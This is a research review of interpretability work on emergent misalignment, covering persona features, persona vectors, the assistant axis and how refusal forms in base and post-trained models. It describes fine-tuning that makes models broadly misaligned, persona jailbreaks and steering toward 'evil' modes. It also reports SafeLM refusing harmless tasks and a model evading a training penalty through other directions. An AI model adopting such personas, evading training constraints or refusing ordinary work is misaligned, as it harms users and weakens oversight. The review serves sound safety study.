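Steering GPT-4o with feature 10 made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate about facts, while steering with a feature for satire did produce factual errors. This is consistent with feature 10 representing a character, since a villain can still know the facts, whereas general damage to the model would probably have made it less accurate too.

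The other nine features are less clearly characters. Several involve sarcasm, and others involve understatement, scathing reviews or first-person narration. Many kinds of speaker can be sarcastic, so some of these features may represent a tone or a genre. Training on obviously wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction and produced more absurd answers, while training on subtly wrong advice activated the understatement feature. No fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the pattern from any single feature, so if training selects a persona, the result is probably a blend.

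A character's name sometimes appears in a reasoning model's chain of thought. When researchers rewarded o3-mini for bad answers, mentions of a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" began to appear in its reasoning. The grader gave the model only a score, so the model can't have copied these names from training answers. A chain of thought may not reveal what causes an answer, but losing a safeguard would not, on its own, obviously lead a model to write about other identities.

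Two choices in the method favour the persona explanation, though. The autoencoder was trained on pretraining text, so it probably has few features for anything that post-training created, which may include refusal. The researchers also looked for features that had become more active, so they would have missed a safeguard that weakened. Their results show that a character-like feature can control misalignment, but don't rule out that a weakened refusal mechanism contributed.

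### Features that fall when others rise

Vetter and colleagues (August 2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They compared each with a model fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes that come from the subject alone. For each model and field, they examined the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most.

Most of these features had no apparent connection to alignment and tracked things like conversation structure, prompt format or particular tokens. The rest changed in much the same way in all four models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell.

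This result connects refusal and broad misalignment more closely than the separate searches for attention heads did. The persona account explains it easily, since a model that moves away from the Assistant should lose several of the Assistant's habits together. But a shared component that feeds all these features would produce the same pattern. The fall in the refusal features may also have little effect on behaviour, because the size of a feature's change did not predict how well the feature controlled misalignment.

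Vetter and colleagues then selected around 30 features per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and added each one to a well-behaved model. About a fifth of them induced misalignment, while random features from the same lists almost never did. A feature's description is therefore a better guide to its effect than the size of its change, though still a poor one. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, normally activates on attempts to put a chatbot into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

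The effective features did not all suggest the same character. On one prompt, three features in Gemma 2 9B produced three different speakers: a would-be ruler of the world, a moralist about gender roles and someone rallying the masses. Most of the effective features share a theme of pursuing power and control. In models that were already misaligned, raising the suppressed safety features restored good behaviour about as well as lowering the harmful ones. One of the features that helped in Llama relates to the assistant's role.

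The harmful features respond to villains in web text, but fine-tuning on that text did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. The persona account can explain this difference, because a story about a villain gives little information about the Assistant, whereas in a dialogue the Assistant speaks the villain's words. Li and colleagues' explanation also fits, because the test questions are more like dialogues than web pages.

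### Vectors for single traits

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts from a named trait, such as evil, sycophancy or hallucination, instead of a misaligned model. An automated process writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two sets of prompts. Steering with the evil vector makes the model propose unethical acts, and steering with the hallucination vector makes it invent facts.

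Training on wrong answers to maths problems made models more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to hallucinate. A single character could have all three traits, since someone who confidently gives wrong answers may be dishonest or careless in other ways. But each trait has its own vector, and activations on a dataset predicted fairly well which traits training on it would induce, which suggests that different datasets shift different traits.

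The maths example doesn't show how closely the sizes of the shifts are correlated. Domingues and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They found that one component explains most of the variation in eight misaligned behaviours, but this may only reflect that some models are easier to change than others.

Anthropic also prevented these shifts by adding the vector for the bad trait during training and removing it afterwards. The added vector already makes the bad answers likely, so training doesn't need to change the weights as much to produce them. This resembles inoculation prompting, with a vector in place of an instruction. Penalising movement along the trait's direction during training works less well. According to Nadaf, when the same research project tried this, the model learned to express the trait along other directions. A persona vector can therefore control a trait even if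 the model can also express that trait in other ways.

### How early the trait vectors appear

Anthropic extracted its vectors from models that had already been post-trained. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for similar vectors in 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in pretraining. A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to be evil, so they described a character called Alex who "operates with intent to cause harm" and asked what Alex would do in situations such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet. They contrasted the model's continuations with ones about a harmless character.

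Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist even earlier, but the method couldn't have found them because the first versions of the model didn't write well enough for it to work. Vectors from very early in pretraining still steered the fully post-trained model, although their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on its post-trained version.

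This is good evidence that some trait representations exist before post-training, at least in OLMo, but weaker evidence that whole characters do. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) and acknowledge that researchers use "persona" loosely for traits, roles and characters. The traits also emerged at different times. The vector for evil reached its full effect within about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

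The vectors for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel during pretraining, which suggests that the two traits may share part of their representation. But after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, only impoliteness became harder to induce. Evil and sycophancy became harder to induce later, when the developers trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. Traits that seem to belong to one unpleasant character can therefore respond separately to training.

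### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters by having Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the direction along which these averages differed most. In all three models, roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, fantastical roles such as bard and ghost were at the other, and the default Assistant was close to the consultant. The roles' positions along this direction were similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92.

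The assistant axis is nearly the same direction, computed more simply:

axis = (average activation as the default Assistant) − (average activation across the other roles)

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis exists before post-training by adding it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, as the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious vocations. Completions of "I would describe myself as" more often included words like "friendly" and "helpful". The direction that marks the Assistant in a post-trained model therefore seems to represent a helpful sort of person in a base model, before the model associates it with being an AI.

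The axis came from the post-trained models, which is a limitation because post-training could have determined which of the base model's many directions it points along. The researchers also had the base version of Gemma read the post-trained model's role-play answers, and the main differences between roles were nearly identical in both models. This shows that the base model represents the roles similarly, though part of the similarity may come from the wording of the answers, since a ghost and a consultant write differently.

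The axis also affects harmful behaviour. Jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant made them much less successful, usually because the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. A change of character should produce this pattern, because a decent person asked how to disrupt a polluting business might suggest a boycott instead of refusing to talk. A mechanism that only made the model refuse would have produced more refusals.

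When a model played a role in one turn of a conversation, its position on the axis moderately predicted how often it answered harmful requests in the next turn. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation. The axis doesn't measure how evil a character is, since angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant but demons gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the Assistant therefore seems to make harmful behaviour possible, and how likely it becomes depends on the new character.

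### A subspace from identical text

All of these methods compare texts that differ in content as well as in speaker. Nadaf avoided this in July 2026 by giving Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response twice, attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a careful one, so any difference in the activations must come from the description of the speaker.

Nadaf averaged these differences over the response and kept the four directions that accounted for most of them, separately for each of four fields, including code and sports. If one field's directions are *u*₁ to *u*₄ and another's are *v*₁ to *v*₄, their overlap is:

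overlap = ¼ × the sum of (*u*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ)² over all 16 pairs

The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random directions, each squared dot product averages 1/5,120, so the overlap is about 0.0008. The overlap across the four fields averaged 0.513, so the model represents recklessness in code and recklessness in sport in partly the same way.

Sharing across fields isn't unique to character, however. When Nadaf contrasted writing styles instead of speakers, the overlap was even higher, at 0.801. But the directions shared by the speaker contrasts have an overlap of only 0.182 with those shared by the style contrasts, and 0.097 with those for topic. These low overlaps are more informative because they show that the speaker subspace is mostly, though not entirely, separate from style and topic.

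Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace barely changed the rate. Removing it from the finished model instead eliminated only 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17 to 52%), perhaps because the rest depends on other directions. When Nadaf added the subspace to the original model at five increasing strengths, the rates of misaligned answers were 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of responses stayed coherent. Nadaf fixed the subspace before using any misaligned model, so it wasn't fitted to the changes that fine-tuning made.

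The subspace also overlaps with the assistant direction (average cosine similarity 0.565), so removing it might have worked by disrupting the Assistant in general. Nadaf repeated the experiment after taking the overlapping part out of the subspace, and misaligned answers again fell to 0.0%. Something more specific than distance from the Assistant seems to prevent the misalignment.

Prevention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, possibly because it could no longer portray a bad character. But both results depend on the same alignment ratings, so anything that makes all the answers look better will lower both. The random control is also weaker than it looks, because it matched the number of directions but not how much of the model's activity they carry. Removing an equally active subspace unrelated to character would be a stricter comparison.

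Another of Nadaf's experiments links misalignment more directly to portraying characters. Nadaf identified the part of the weights that had changed in each of three misaligned models and kept it fixed during a new fine-tune. The model's preference for misaligned answers fell 3.6 times as far as under a random constraint. Its score for depicting a capable bad author on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50, whereas the random constraint left it almost unchanged at 9.56. The model therefore seems to use much the same weights for writing a villain on request as for behaving like one unprompted. But the effect on misalignment was barely significant, and Nadaf hasn't measured how this part of the weights relates to the subspace in the activations.

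Because Nadaf extracted the subspace from an instruction-tuned model, post-training could have created it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results make it plausible that the subspace originated in pretraining, but they studied a different model and different contrasts. Nadaf's results also come from a single 14-billion-parameter model, though Nadaf cites work by Drake and Eberstadt in which the same kind of removal reduced misalignment at two other sizes. In Nadaf's fine-tunes, insecure code presented as teaching material caused at least as much misalignment as the ordinary version, whereas the persona account predicts that it would cause less.

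### Signs that the new character is not simply evil

If fine-tuning replaced the Assistant with a villain, the resulting model should answer a questionnaire as a villain would. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, first released in May 2026) compares fine-tuned models with models playing villains. When told to play toxic characters, the original models lowered their ratings for the importance of care and fairness. The models fine-tuned on insecure code, answering as themselves, kept these ratings high, and most of them gave high ratings to every moral value in the questionnaire. A villain might lie about caring for others, but it would have no obvious reason to exaggerate its respect for the other values too.

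The fine-tuned models also became worse at playing other people. Costa and Vicente asked GPT-4o to answer as each of 100 ordinary personas, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants. The original model chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. Across four models, the consistency of repeated answers fell by an average of 75% with insecure code and 60% with secure code, so fine-tuning on any code seems to cause most of the instability.

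Inside Qwen3-235B, Costa and Vicente measured how many dimensions the model uses to tell 1,000 personas apart. If *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular directions, the effective number of dimensions is:

(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + …)² / (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + …)

For example, variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2. Moving every persona the same distance towards evil would leave this number unchanged, because the differences between them would stay the same. At the final layer, the number was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the change in the secure-code model. But averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop was about half a percentage point. There was also only one training run for each kind of code.

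These results, like Li and colleagues' comparison with models told to act evil, are evidence against the idea that the model switches completely to one evil persona. They don't rule out a partial shift, and Costa and Vicente think that a model can shift towards darker characters while also becoming worse at portraying characters. A blend of personas that changes with context fits nearly all the evidence but is hard to refute. To make this explanation testable, its supporters would need to predict which blend a given dataset should produce and which traits should come with it.

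### Refusal in base models

Language models can refuse harmful requests before any fine-tuning, though researchers used to assume that they learned to refuse only during it. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues gave three base models 100 harmful requests in the form of a dialogue. The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. The base models refused only 3% of harmless requests.

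In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model produced more refusals, and ablating it nearly eliminated them. Fine-tuning therefore appeared to strengthen an existing mechanism. But both models came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining data may contain chatbot refusals. A reader commenting on *Base LLMs Refuse Too* on the forum LessWrong added that neither model was trained on unfiltered web text.

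LLaMA 1 7B is a better test because its web data predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Steering it with its own refusal direction often made it say it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Ablation did not stop it from refusing. Kissane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changed the mechanism more in this model, though they note that LLaMA 1 is also less capable.

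Later work found less continuity. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a direction from the base model controls refusal in the finished model, the reverse of transferring the chat model's direction to the base model. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused when the researchers used directions from three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The "example answers only" version was fine-tuned separately from the base model, without the later stages of post-training.

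| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself | 1 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned on example answers only | 36 | 98 |
| Base model | 95 | 8 |

The base model's direction had almost no effect, and its cosine similarity with the other two was very low. A direction that separates true statements from false ones worked about equally well whether it came from the base model or the post-trained model. Post-training therefore seems to preserve the model's representation of truth but change what controls refusal.

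Adding the base model's direction to the base model itself raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, so the direction does control refusal there to some extent. Its weak effect when added to the finished model therefore suggests a real change between the two models. The ablation result is less informative, because ablation hardly worked in the base model either, lowering refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. The direction from the separate fine-tune worked fairly well in the finished model, although different developers had trained the two from the same base. Their training data may have contained similar refusals, or both groups may have built on something already in the base model. The second explanation has some support, because adding the base model's direction to the separate fine-tune made it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

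Evidence from OLMo-3-7B also suggests that the refusal direction is mostly new. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a cosine similarity of 0.155 between the finished model's refusal direction and its precursor in the base model. This is twice the similarity for a matched control, but the precursor still accounts for only about 2.4% of the final direction's squared length. By contrast, the model's representation of moral content forms during pretraining, and post-training rotates it only once, by about 40 degrees.

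Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied the same base model, OLMo, and found that vectors for evil from very early in pretraining still steer the post-trained model. Evil therefore seems to be inherited from pretraining in OLMo, while the refusal direction comes largely from post-training. But the two findings rest on different measures. The early trait vectors worked even though their cosine similarity with their later versions was only about 0.3, so the precursor of the refusal direction might also have some effect on the post-trained model. Adding it to that model would test this.

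### Whether refusal belongs to a character

If refusal belongs to a character, a base model should refuse more when the text suggests a speaker who would refuse. An informal experiment in the comments on *Base LLMs Refuse Too* supports this. Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the text labelled the speakers only "User" and "Assistant". When an introduction described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, the model refused 100%. The introduction didn't mention declining requests, so the model seems to have associated refusal with that kind of speaker. But many of the refusals were claims of incompetence, and the model often wrote nonsense.

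A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Base LLMs Refuse Too* suggested a sharper version of the test. The reader predicted that a base model would portray a "henchman" as having fewer scruples than an "assistant". If the henchman refused just as often, refusal would look more like a general response to harmful requests than a trait of the speaker.

Developers can also teach refusal through pretraining text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes models pretrained on text that includes regular reflections on safety. Before any fine-tuning, attacks on the ordinary base model succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 2.9% and 1.0% for two versions trained with the reflections. The reflections might teach the model what a conscientious writer is like, or they might just teach it that a warning usually follows dangerous material.

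Some refusals look more like the second kind of learning, a habit that certain words trigger, because no sensible character would object to the request. SafeLM, another model that *Beyond Safe Data* examines, refused to help with a nappy advertisement because it wouldn't assist with anything about children's products. It also refused to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare because the style wasn't appropriate.

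Refusal in base models seems to be associated with one kind of speaker, the polite assistant, more than with text in general. Post-training then appears to build a largely new refusal mechanism in Llama 3.1 and OLMo. Vetter and colleagues found that refusal features fall along with assistant-identity features, which suggests that this mechanism is still tied to the Assistant. But the tie may be loose, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoids continuing instructions for making anthrax even when no assistant appears in the text. A trait that began with one character may have become a more general behavior.
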